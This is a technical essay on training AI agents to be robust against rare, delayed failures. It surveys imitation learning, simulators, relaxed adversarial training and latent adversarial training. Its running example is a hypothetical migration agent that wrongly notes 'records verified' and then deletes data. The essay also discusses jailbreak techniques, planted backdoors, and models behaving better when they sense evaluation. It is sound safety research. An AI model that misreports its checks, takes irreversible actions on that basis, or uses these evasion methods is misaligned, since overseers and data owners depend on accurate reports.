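The gap at each step depends on what the agent will do later, so training at one step can change the gap at another. At step 12, the gap equals the probability that the agent deletes the old copy after writing the false note. Suppose its developers train it to run the check again before deleting anything, and it does so 98% of the time. The gap at step 12 falls from 1 to 0.02, and an adversary that attacks only steps with large gaps will stop attacking step 12. If a later update makes the agent rely on its notes without rechecking, step 12 becomes decisive again, but the training no longer includes attacks on it.

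Du and colleagues observed such a shift in their experiments. They tracked the points on a successful run from which the agent could finish at least 80% of the time. Early in training, these points were close to the end of the run. Later, they extended back to where about 60% of the steps remained, and the starting points worth practising moved back with them.

Developers can recalculate the gaps after each round of training, though this requires more restarts. They can also keep testing some steps that look unimportant. When Feng and colleagues gathered data using only their adversary's current strategy, the adversary stopped trying some manoeuvres that could cause crashes, and the estimated crash rate was too low. They corrected this by gathering data with a fixed strategy that made a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated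 Vehicles* (2024) averages the risk estimates of several models and keeps any state whose average is above zero. If none of the estimates is negative, one positive estimate is enough to keep the state.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the targeted ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This protects developers from doing much worse than they would with random testing alone, but the added tests won't reveal a failure that is too rare for random testing to find.

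### Failures with no decisive step

Suppose the migration agent loosens one permission at each of 28 steps to get past minor errors, until customers can read each other's records. Each change looks like a reasonable fix, and skipping any one of them would have made little difference. An adversary that looks for single steps with a large effect on the outcome will therefore find none.

Fan and colleagues take their data as evidence that failures usually build up from many local mistakes. In failed GAIA runs, 62.6% of steps were labelled wrong, compared with 12.4% in successful ones. But their labelling rules also count a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier uncorrected mistake. One decisive error near the start would therefore produce much the same figures as many local mistakes.

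Even when a run drifts into failure, the probability of failure rises from nearly zero at the start to one at the end. Over 50 steps, at least one step must raise it by about 0.02 or more. A tester could lower the threshold for a decisive step to catch these, but small differences take many continuations to measure. If two actions each lead to failure about half the time, measuring a difference of two percentage points with a margin of error no larger than the difference takes roughly 4,800 continuations from each action. A difference of 50 points takes fewer than ten.

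It may be easier to start from the harmful result and search for a path that leads there. In what they call an enchanting attack, Lin and colleagues chose a target state for a game-playing program and planned a sequence of actions towards it, using a model that predicts future video frames. They altered each picture the program saw to make it take the next planned action, then planned again from the state it reached. In three of the five games, they steered the program to targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. In the permissions example, the target would be a system in which customers can read each other's records. Someone still has to think of that target, and steering the agent at every step loses the advantage of attacking only the decisive ones.

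### Steps that look harmless

A step that looks harmless, such as the false note, can decide a deferred failure. The danger measure for cars covers only the next second, or about ten simulation steps. A measure with the same ten-step range would keep step 41 of the migration but discard step 12, because the deletion comes 29 steps later. Dense reinforcement learning can pass credit across the 28 uneventful steps in between, but only if the measure marks the states at both ends as critical.

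Fan and colleagues found that models had particular trouble with steps that people had labelled neutral, often labelling them helpful instead. They point out that the value of such a step may become clear only from later events, such as whether the agent uses the information it found.

Restarts avoid this problem because they don't rely on how a step looks. If a tester restores the run to the moment after the time-out, makes the agent write "records verified" and lets it continue from there 20 times, all 20 runs will end with lost records. The tester must still think of causing the time-out and of including that note among the options. The loss also has to show up before the run is scored. If the agent leaves the deletion for a session three weeks later, all 20 continuations will look successful and the measured gap at step 12 will be zero.

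## Can training on the agent's own or simulated rollouts close the gap?

A tester who restarts the migration after the time-out and makes the agent write "records verified" has already guessed what might go wrong. Developers can avoid guessing by letting the agent run, collecting the situations it reaches, and training it on what it should have done in them. Researchers call this data on-policy because the current version of the agent reached those situations itself.

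### Asking an expert about the agent's own situations

Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In the first round, an expert does the task and the learner trains on the recordings. In each later round, the learner does the task, the expert labels every situation it reached with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. In early rounds, the expert can also take over some of the steps, because a beginner's mistakes lead to many situations that a better learner never reaches.

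Plain imitation can lose on the order of $H^2$ because its low error rate applies only to the expert's situations. To see what changes when the error rate is low in the learner's own situations, let $L_t$ be the expected loss when the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. $L_0$ is then the expert's loss and $L_H$ the learner's. $L_t$ and $L_{t-1}$ differ only in who acts at step $t$. If the learner disagrees with the expert there with probability $\epsilon_t$, and one wrong action costs at most $u$ when the expert takes over straight afterwards, then

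$$L_H - L_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{H}(L_t - L_{t-1}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} u\,\epsilon_t = uH\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average of the $\epsilon_t$. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to $H$. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 0.3 if a mistake costs three steps. If a mistake spoils the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is 10, no better than for plain imitation. This fits Rajaraman and colleagues' finding that in sufficiently unforgiving environments, even a learner that can question the expert suffers a quadratic loss.

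In the migration, the false note does almost no harm if an expert takes over at step 13 and reruns the check. But no expert can undo the deletion at step 41, so DAgger's guarantee is weakest for irreversible actions.

DAgger worked well in practice on two video games. In a kart racing game, a learner trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track, and adding more laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., a learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get past one at close range. The DAgger learner also got stuck at first, but it learned to get free once the expert had labelled those situations.

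These results took about 1,000 labels per round for the kart and 5,000 per round for Mario, where Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds. The Mario labels were easy to get because the expert was a planning program that could simulate the game's future. For the migration, a human expert would have to label about 2,000 runs of 50 steps to see one time-out. At a minute per label, those 100,000 labels would take nearly ten months of full-time work.

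A learner also has trouble imitating an expert who uses information it lacks. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines why robots that imitate people often do better when they carry out several planned movements before looking again. In a furniture-assembly task, whether the expert had relied on memory made much more difference than reducing compounding errors, which the researchers did partly with a variant of DAgger. Limiting those errors is the usual explanation for the benefit of looking less often. The robots received only the last two camera images, so they couldn't reproduce decisions based on anything earlier. With a long enough history, they did best when they looked again after every movement.

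A migration agent would have the same trouble if its harness had trimmed the old log files and its expert could compare the two databases directly. The expert would delete the old copy whenever the new one was complete and keep it otherwise, but the agent couldn't tell the two cases apart. Since the new database is nearly always complete, the agent would learn to delete the old copy. It would learn more from an expert who ignored the hidden information and always repeated the check before deleting.

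### A stronger model as the expert

Developers of language models often use a stronger model as the expert, in a method called on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own trajectories, and the teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to take each action given the same history. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

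where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every action the same probability, and it grows as the student favours actions that the teacher considers unlikely. In practice, developers compare the models token by token. The teacher only has to read the finished text, which costs far less than a human label at every step.

This method can also correct a mistake before the student makes it. After a time-out, the migration agent has a 1% probability of writing the false note. Training that rewards only the final outcome provides no signal about the note until a run contains it, which happens once in 200,000 runs. Comparing all the student's probabilities with the teacher's shows the difference whenever the check times out, which happens once in 2,000 runs.

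The teacher is less useful once the false note is in the history. If the time-out message is gone and the note says "records verified", the teacher will probably approve the deletion too. On-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher in the situations the student reaches, so the student also learns any mistakes the teacher makes there.

Training on an agent's own runs does not always produce the safer agent. In PIPETTE's tests, agents trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts completed more ordinary tasks than agents trained to copy recorded actions, but more attacks succeeded against them.

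### Training an agent to recover

An agent that could repair its own mistakes would have a small $u$ without an expert's help. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, does this. A judging model found errors in 79.4% of its runs on the tool-use tasks of BFCL-v3 and in 96.0% of its runs on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench. The agent recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps. It corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that had any, and in only 3.4% of such runs on τ²-Bench.

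Li and Cai's training method arranges several attempts at the same task into a tree, which branches where attempts that began identically first differ. At each branching point, they group the attempts by what happened in the next few steps and calculate the variance of the groups' average rewards. If one continuation averages 0.9 and another 0.1, the variance is 0.16, which marks the point as worth revisiting. They compare the worst attempt through that point with one that did at least as well, and a stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider. They then restore the environment to a saved state after the questionable steps, and the agent continues from there with the hint. They also look for loops in which the agent repeats itself and generate hints from those in the same way.

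The actions in the new continuation receive the credit

$$\hat A = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\tilde r - r}{\sigma},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

where $\tilde r$ is the new reward, $r$ is the reward of the original attempt, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the credit for branching decisions across the training batch. Before updating the model, Li and Cai remove the hint from the text, so the agent learns to take the recovering actions without it.

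In one example, the trained agent had to set a budget worth 20,000 renminbi. It converted the amount to 2,857.14 dollars but set the limit to 20,000. In its written reasoning, it then noticed the error, and it corrected the limit.

The 8-billion-parameter model's average score over both benchmarks rose from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 41.3 for Reinforce++, a standard reinforcement learning method. Only part of this gain came from practising recovery, because assigning credit along the tree raised the score to 43.2 without any hints or new continuations. The agent recovered from wrong steps only 2.49 percentage points more often than with Reinforce++, a small difference given that a model decides what counts as an error. The training therefore seems to have prevented mistakes more than it taught the agent to repair them.

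This method gives developers histories that contain the agent's own mistakes, with matching logs and notes, and nobody has to write them by hand. But it finds branching points by their effect on the reward. If the company only discovers months later that records are missing, the migration runs with and without the false note all score as successes, so the reward variance is zero and the method skips the point where they diverge.

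### A model that plays the environment

An agent can't practise on a company's only copy of its records. Other environments are slow or expensive to run, or can't return to an earlier state. Developers can instead train a world model, which uses the history and the agent's latest action to predict what the environment would return. OpenAI's attacker for Atlas also practised in a simulator.

Small errors in a simulator add up. Let $\delta$ be the average error it introduces at each step, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let $d_t$ be the same distance between real and simulated histories after $t$ steps. A simulated history can differ from a real one because it already differed a step earlier or because the latest prediction added something new. If the agent and the starting point are the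 same in both, then

$$d_t \le d_{t-1} + \delta, \qquad d_0 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_t \le t\delta$$

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses a lemma of this form. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the total reward can be wrong by at most $\delta(1 + 2 + \dots + H) = \delta H(H+1)/2$. This bound is quadratic in the horizon, like the loss in imitation learning.

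With $\delta = 0.001$, the simulated failure rate of a 50-step migration can be off by up to five percentage points, and after 1,000 steps the bound guarantees nothing. Five points is 10,000 times the migration's real failure rate of one in 200,000, so a simulator could leave out the failure altogether and still satisfy the bound.

Janner and colleagues' remedy is to simulate only a few steps at a time, starting each rollout from a state that the agent reached in the real environment. Suppose a rollout lasts $k$ steps, and a reward $t$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. Their bound on how far the real reward can fall short of the simulated one then simplifies to

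$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\epsilon_m\right]$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a step, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the real data, and $\epsilon_m$ is the simulator's error per step under the new policy. Longer rollouts shrink the term with $\epsilon_\pi$, because they move the agent away from situations that only its older version would have chosen. They also increase the term with $\epsilon_m$. The bound is lowest at roughly

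$$k^* \approx \frac{\ln(\epsilon_\pi/\epsilon_m)}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi = 0.02$ and $\epsilon_m = 0.01$, this comes to 69 steps. If the simulator's error is at least as large as the policy's change, then under the formula it is best not to simulate.

In Janner and colleagues' tests with simulated robots, their method needed 300,000 real steps on one task to match a standard method's performance after three million. On a hopping task, rollouts that grew from one step to 15 during training worked best, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the simulator was too inaccurate for effective learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends short rollouts from real states. According to the book, such training often uses 5 to 20 simulated steps for each real one, and the real steps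 limit the simulator's bias.

Short rollouts are poorly suited to deferred actions. In the migration, a ten-step rollout that begins just after the time-out ends at step 22, long before the deletion. A rollout that begins at step 35 would include the deletion, but it would have to start from a real history that already contains the false note.

Another remedy is to apply DAgger to the simulator. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes Data as Demonstrator, a method that trains a predictor on its own earlier predictions so that it learns to correct them. As with the agent, this helps only where developers have real outcomes to correct the simulator against.

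### Simulators made from language models

A language model that simulates a computer has to keep track of the effects of earlier actions, including those that produced no visible result. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file and gets no message. If the agent tries to open the file many turns later, the simulator should report that the file doesn't exist. A simulator that doesn't track the deletion might invent contents for it.

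The researchers tested this by letting an agent act in a simulated version of ALFWorld, the text-based household, and then replaying its actions in the original. Their simulator, Trace2Env, keeps an explicit record of the current state and checks each proposed change before accepting it. The agent's actions remained valid in the original more often when Trace2Env had simulated the environment than when a language model had done so from a prompt alone.

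Tests of single predictions can miss this kind of forgetting. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for these simulators, supplies the correct state before every action, which separates mistakes in the next prediction from mistakes that build up over a run. A simulator could do well on such a test and still lose track, after 30 steps, of what has happened.

For the migration, the obvious solution is to store the records in a real database and have the language model generate only the rest. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes systems that keep the simulated environment's state in an SQLite database, so that tool calls become queries whose results a program can check.

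### What transferred to real environments

The most detailed results on transfer come from DreamGym, a system introduced in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It is built around a model with eight billion parameters that learned from recorded runs to predict the next state and the reward. The model works with simplified descriptions, such as a plain list of products instead of a web page's code. DreamGym also generates variations on tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, because the agent learns most from those.

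The table gives success rates in the original environments, averaged over the three small models used as agents. All the agents learned by comparing several attempts at the same task. The last column is for agents that trained first in DreamGym and then briefly in the real environment.

| Environment | Real training (80,000 steps) | DreamGym only (no real steps) | DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps |
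|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (simulated shop) | 64.4% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 72.0% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 6.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |

Simulated training matched real training in the shop and fell somewhat short in the household. It beat real training on the websites, where real training is slow and the environment is hard to reset, but the agents still failed nearly 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues write that these agents succeeded more than 30% of the time, but their own results table contradicts this. A short period of real training afterwards helped in the shop and the household. The figures for simulated training leave out the real interactions in the recordings that DreamGym's model learned from.

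*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that, in Simia-RL, agents trained in simulation did better on a set of office tasks than agents trained in the real environment. The survey suggests that a simulator may give a more consistent training signal than a noisy real system.

Chen and colleagues argue that training environments don't have to be perfectly realistic if the experience is varied, informative and causally sound. Their results support this for training agents to complete tasks, where a simplified web page still shows the agent which product to buy. The results are less informative about safety training, because a failure can depend on a detail that the simplification removes, such as a warning in the middle of a log file. Transfer also weakened as the environments became less alike. Agents trained on one web environment did fairly well on the other, but their performance dropped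 sharply in the household environment.

Simulators have a clearer advantage in producing rare events on request. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes simulators that learned from more than ten million recorded runs and cover seven kinds of environment, including terminals and phone screens. Developers can specify what should go wrong. In one example, the disk is nearly full, so a software package downloads but fails to unpack. The team reports that training with such disturbances produced better agents than training in real environments alone. For the migration, a developer could request a time-out in every run, but someone would first have to identify time-outs as a possible failure.

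### Rare failures, longer runs and unreliable judges

Without such deliberate disturbances, on-policy data mostly contains what the agent usually does. Suppose the migration agent mishandled every time-out. It would disagree with the expert at one step in every 2,000 runs, or about one step in 100,000. DAgger measures error by averaging over the agent's own steps, so the agent would score very well. Because each new batch of runs would contain so few time-outs, the agent could also learn to handle them and then lose that ability in a later update without its developers noticing.

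Training runs may also be shorter than real ones. OpenAI has said that its long-running models may work for hours, days or even weeks. If a developer trained the migration agent on runs that stopped at step 30 to save computation, none of those runs would reach the deletion that the false note leads to. Developers can save the state of a long real run and let the agent continue from there, as Li and Cai do within their much shorter tasks. Each saved state supplies a realistic long history, but that history comes from the version of the agent that made the run, which may not be the version being trained.

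Training also requires a way to judge each run. BFCL-v3 and τ²-Bench supply a score, but most real jobs have no such scorer. A model can do the judging, though even the best one in Fan and colleagues' tests often failed to locate the first mistake. DreamGym and Simia-RL each use a single model to simulate the environment and assign the reward. If that model fails to keep track of the fact that half the records never arrived, it will show the agent a complete database and then score the run as a success.

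### A predictor that hides the failure

Some failures are too dangerous to produce for real, even once. Developers could instead train a predictor to forecast the whole trajectory an agent would follow in the dangerous situation. A classifier would then check the forecast for signs that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. If it found any, the developers would penalise the agent, train it to behave more safely, and repeat the process.

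The objection to this scheme is that the classifier evaluates only forecasts, not the real trajectory. If the predictor makes harmful behaviour look harmless, training can improve the forecasts without stopping the behaviour. Developers therefore need a predictor that reports accurately even when nobody can check its forecasts. This is an instance of an unsolved problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. According to this argument, adversarial training against misdirected goals is at least as hard as solving that problem.

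The argument identifies a real weakness, because an agent can avoid the penalty either by giving up the wrong goal or by pursuing it only in ways that the predictor fails to forecast. Both bring the measured failure rate to zero, just as a backdoored model can pass its tests by recognising its trigger more precisely. The predictor can miss these failures without being deceitful. If it has learned from a million uneventful runs, it will tend to forecast another because that is the most likely outcome. Deliberate concealment would require a predictor with aims of its own, and the argument includes no evidence that training a model to predict accurately would produce one.

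The conclusion is too broad, because many forms of adversarial training don't rely on forecasts. When contractors attacked Redwood Research's injury filter, they could read the passages and check whether the filter had made a mistake. Developers can also run the real agent and simulate only its environment, as DreamGym does. If the agent orders the deletion, that command appears in the record whatever the simulator returns. The simulator can still misrepresent the result. An agent that recognises the simulation may also behave better in it than elsewhere, as o3 and o4-mini did when thinking about being evaluated.

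Where real runs are practical, developers can check the simulator's forecasts against them. If they replay 300 randomly chosen simulated runs in the real environment and find no hidden failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the simulator hides a failure in fewer than about 1% of such runs. This check doesn't cover situations too dangerous to create, so the objection still fully applies to those. It can cover the migration, because a company can duplicate both databases, let the agent delete the duplicate of the old one, and count the missing records.

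## Can an agent be trained against a failure that nobody can produce?

A trainer can use a copy of a company's databases but can't write an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048. Christiano, who proposed that example, also suggested a workaround called relaxed adversarial training. The adversary describes a class of situations instead of supplying an input on which the agent fails. An overseer, which could be a person working with other models, then estimates how likely the agent is to fail in those situations.

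### Describing a situation instead of building it

Let $\alpha$ be a description that is either true or false of any given run, and let $F$ be the event that the agent fails. The trainer penalises the agent by

$$P(\alpha)\times P(F \mid \alpha)$$

where both probabilities are the overseer's estimates for real use. The adversary looks for the description that makes this product largest, and training adjusts the agent to make it smaller. The product is the probability that a run fits the description and also fails, so it can't exceed the agent's total failure rate. It equals that rate if every failure fits the description.

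For the database migration, the adversary might offer the description "the check at step 12 was wrongly reported as passed". Suppose this happens only after a time-out, so that $P(\alpha)$ is one in 200,000, as before. If the agent always then deletes the old copy, $P(F \mid \alpha)$ is 1 and the penalty is 0.000005. If training makes the agent repeat the check in 98% of such runs before it deletes anything, the penalty falls to 0.0000001. Both penalties are tiny compared with the reward for finishing a migration, so developers would also have to weight them by the harm done.

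Nobody had to write a convincing 40-step history to get these numbers. The description also covers false reports with other causes, such as a check of only half the tables, provided the overseer allows for such reports.

A vaguer description would give the same penalty. "The run lasts 50 steps" is true of every migration, so $P(\alpha)$ is 1 and $P(F \mid \alpha)$ is one in 200,000. But the overseer would have to work out the agent's whole failure rate without help from the description. A good description narrows the problem to a question the overseer can answer. In the RSA-2048 example, the overseer would estimate the chance that someone publishes the factors and the agent reads them. The overseer would then have to work out from the model's internal computation, without a sample input, that the agent would misbehave.

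An earlier version of the proposal left out $P(\alpha)$, so it had to exclude descriptions such as "a history that would make the agent destroy the records", because any agent would fail in a situation defined by its failure. With $P(\alpha)$ included, such a description is harmless if the situation is very unlikely.

### What the overseer has to know

Watching ordinary runs isn't enough to estimate $P(F \mid \alpha)$. One migration agent might delete the old copy because its own notes read "records verified", and another because the harness has recorded a complete check. The two behave identically unless the notes are wrong. The overseer has to know which information controls the deletion and whether the agent can delete the copy without relying on that information.

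The overseer might learn this from runs that end well, because the first agent relies on its notes in those runs too. Supporters of the proposal make a similar argument about models that pursue a wrong aim competently. Training can make a model competent only at computations it uses during training, so the computations behind competent misbehaviour must also be active on ordinary data. For example, a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 would have to test each input for them. However, the test could be deliberately obscure, and telling whether two circuits compute the same function is computationally hard in general.

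The argument also doesn't apply to plain incompetence. The original proposal counts an honest mistake as acceptable behaviour, and deleting a database because of a misleading note is probably one. Developers could still define losing records as a failure, but they would have less reason to expect the overseer to find every cause.

The overseer should start out uncertain and lower its estimate of the risk only as it comes to understand the agent. Otherwise, a dangerous agent could pass because it is hard to understand. But this rule also penalises a safe agent that is hard to understand, so training must find an agent that is safe, does its job well and is transparent enough for the overseer to confirm its safety. This is probably the scheme's hardest condition to meet. Repeated training against the overseer's estimate could also remove the failures that the overseer recognises and leave the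 rest, which is the same weakness as training against a predictor's forecasts.

ARC is working on part of the problem by researching how to estimate risk from a model's internal structure. It says this research needs, among other things, a mathematically precise function that scores outcomes and a way to deal with real-world inputs, whose distribution developers often know only through a large number of examples. For the migration, comparing the two databases could supply the score, but the distribution of all the log files the agent might read is much harder to specify.

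### Changing the activations instead of the input

Another way to make the adversary's job easier is to let it alter the model's internal computation directly. A neural network converts its input, layer by layer, into lists of numbers called activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into an early part $f_\theta$, which produces the activations at some layer, and a later part $g_\theta$, which turns them into an output. They then solve

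$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is the formula for image classifiers with the disturbance $\delta_i$ moved from the input $x_i$ to the activations. As before, $y_i$ is the correct output, $L$ is the loss, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. The adversary can follow the gradient because activations, unlike text, vary continuously.

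In a simple case, the agent deletes the old copy whenever the score $w \cdot \ell$ is positive, where $\ell$ is the list of activations and $w$ is a list of weights. The worst disturbance of size $\epsilon$ raises the score by $\epsilon\|w\|$. Suppose the score is −3 and $\|w\|$ is 2. When $\epsilon$ is 1, the score rises only to −1, so the agent keeps the old copy. When $\epsilon$ is 2, the score reaches +1 and the agent deletes it.

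Latent adversarial training therefore offers a different kind of coverage from the usual one. If training fully succeeds for a history $h$, it also protects the agent in every history $h'$ for which

$$\|f_\theta(h') - f_\theta(h)\| \le \epsilon$$

however different the two are in wording, as long as the right action is the same in both. Casper and colleagues' hope is that failures that are hard to reach by changing the input will be easier to reach from inside, where the network represents its input in a more compressed and abstract form.

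They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes to the activations. They trained with disturbances of several sizes for each method and plotted performance on normal data against robustness, because a method can easily improve one by worsening the other. They then measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. On photographs, against 18 kinds of attack left out of training, latent adversarial training improved this area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did.

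The advantage nearly disappeared on text. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on the injury passages that Ziegler and colleagues had collected, then tested it on the attacks that people had written against Redwood's filters. The improvement was only 1.1% greater than with the comparison method. That method altered the embeddings, the numbers into which a language model first converts each token, so it didn't search for text either.

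### Steering towards a particular failure

The adversary in these experiments tried to increase the loss in any way it could. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a target instead. For each prompt, they had a good answer $y_i$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y_i$, and the adversary solved

$$\min_{\delta_i} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde y_i\big)$$

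so that the harmful answer became as likely as possible. The researchers then trained the model to give the good answer despite the disturbance. They changed only the activations for the prompt, usually at four layers spread evenly through the network, and mixed in harmless conversations or penalised changes in how the model handled them.

The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, a small chat model. The first six rows give attack success rates. PAIR uses another model to rewrite harmful requests, and prefilling supplies the opening words of a harmful answer. AutoPrompt and GCG search for strings of tokens that make the model comply, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

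| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

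Training against internal attacks made the model harder to jailbreak but modestly reduced its general knowledge. The last column combines attacks on the embeddings with attacks on deeper layers, so it doesn't show how much the deeper ones contributed. On an older model, Llama-2-7B, the same combination matched or outperformed R2D2, which trains on text attacks, on all but one measure and needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Sheshadri and colleagues still found ways to jailbreak their Llama-3 model by hand.

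Giving the adversary a target helps only if the developers know which failure they want to prevent. When Sheshadri and colleagues removed the target, the results were similar against some attacks and much worse against others.

### Planted triggers

Both groups also tested the method on backdoors without using the triggers in training, as in the Sleeper Agents experiment. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in their image classifier. Four responded to a small patch pasted onto the picture, and four to a feature that occurred naturally in some photographs. For the patches, latent training improved the trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, but for the natural features it improved it only 1.5% more. In the injury classifier, where each backdoor was one mislabelled passage repeated 250 times, the difference was 1.0%.

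The weak result for natural features is a bad sign for agents like the one in the migration. A sentence in that agent's own notes triggers the failure, and the same sentence appears in nearly every successful run, so the trigger is much more like an ordinary object in a photograph than a pasted patch.

Sheshadri and colleagues added internal attacks to a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They report that this removed backdoors from language models much more effectively than the method alone, even though the trainers didn't know the trigger and had only a vague idea of the bad response. But adding the attacks also lowered the quality of ordinary answers. For example, with a backdoor triggered by "CalatheaOrnata", answers to prompts without the trigger had an average quality score of 2.64 before training, 3.56 after preference training alone and 3.08 with the attacks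 added.

Their suggestion that their method solves the problem raised by Sleeper Agents seems too strong. Casper and colleagues found settings in which both ordinary and latent adversarial training made a language model more susceptible to its backdoor. The results of the later attempts to recreate sleeper agents also varied with the optimiser and model size, so success on a few planted triggers is weak evidence about other triggers.

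### From single answers to agents

These experiments tested classifiers and chat models on single responses. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) also studies how models refuse requests. None of this work shows whether the method protects an agent that acts over many steps.

A developer could try it on the migration by starting from a history that still contains the time-out message. The good response would be to repeat the check, and the harmful one would be to delete the old copy. The adversary would alter the activations until deletion became likely, and training would teach the agent to repeat the check anyway. The developer would have to know that deletion was dangerous, but wouldn't have to anticipate the false note. If the note affects the activations in much the same way as the adversary does, the training might also protect against the note.

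But this trains the agent on one decision at a time. To learn how a disturbance at step 12 affects step 41, the developer would have to run the agent through the steps in between, and the adversary's reward would be delayed, as it is for an adversary that plants text.

### Internal states that no input can cause

An adversary that can alter an agent's activations may put the agent into a state that no real history could produce. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some activations don't correspond to any input. They consider this useful because an adversary that can go beyond the known inputs may reach failures that developers haven't identified. They also keep each altered activation within the range found in the current batch of training examples, which reduces the risk of producing irrelevant states. Even so, each activation could be within its normal range while the combination never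 occurs.

A reasonable reply is that training on impossible states does no harm in itself if the agent still works well in possible ones. The Llama-3 results mostly support this, since the model answered 99.8% of harmless requests. But those requests and the MMLU questions don't test whether an agent can still judge evidence. If the adversary can erase every internal sign of the time-out, the agent can't tell a failed check from a successful one. Training could then teach it to distrust all checks, and it would never finish a migration. So developers would need to measure how often the agent completes ordinary migrations and how often it repeats checks unnecessarily.

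Leaving real states out of training is a bigger danger than including impossible ones. After 40 steps of its own mistakes, an agent's activations may be further than $\epsilon$ from anything in the training data, or outside the range that Casper and colleagues allow. A larger $\epsilon$ would include more of these states, but it would also make it harder for the agent to resist the adversary without losing useful behaviour. Developers who have never seen the failure can't tell whether their chosen $\epsilon$ is large enough to include it.

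### Fewer trajectories that matter

Developers can also change the agent's job so that fewer trajectories can lead to serious harm. Ziegler and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if no single action in it is catastrophic. In such a setting, developers can aim for good average performance and use further training to correct mistakes as they appear.

They can start by making runs shorter. Suppose five sessions of ten steps replace the 50-step migration, and each session begins with an empty context. With ten outcomes per step, a session has $10^{10}$ trajectories from any one starting point. If the harness passes on only three yes-or-no facts (whether the records are copied, whether the check passed and whether the old copy still exists), there are at most eight starting points per session. The total is then

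$$5 \times 8 \times 10^{10} = 4 \times 10^{11}$$

instead of $10^{50}$. At a billion tests per second, that would take under seven minutes. The saving disappears if the sessions communicate through the agent's own notes, because the notes can carry almost anything from one session to the next, including the false claim that the records are verified.

The drawback is that the agent loses whatever the harness doesn't pass on. It may reset a permission with no record of why an earlier session changed it, or repeat hours of work. Three facts might be enough for a routine migration, but nobody can say in advance which facts the next session of an open-ended research project will need.

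A second person or program can also confirm each irreversible action before it takes effect. In the migration, a person who approved every deletion would read 200,000 requests for each one that should be refused. At a minute per request, this would take nearly 20 months of full-time work. The false note would probably lead the reviewer to approve the bad request too. Having the harness compare the databases itself would be cheaper and safer, but someone has to write such a test for every kind of irreversible action.

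Making an action reversible can help a lot even if the agent fails just as often. Suppose an agent has had $n$ clean test runs and will do $m$ real ones under the same conditions. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely before the tests, the probability of at least one failure in use is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

With 200,000 test runs and 10,000 real ones, the probability of at least one failure is about 4.8%, and the probability of at least two is 0.23%. If a company can notice the first failure in time and recover from it, so that only a second would be a disaster, its risk of disaster is about a twentieth as large.

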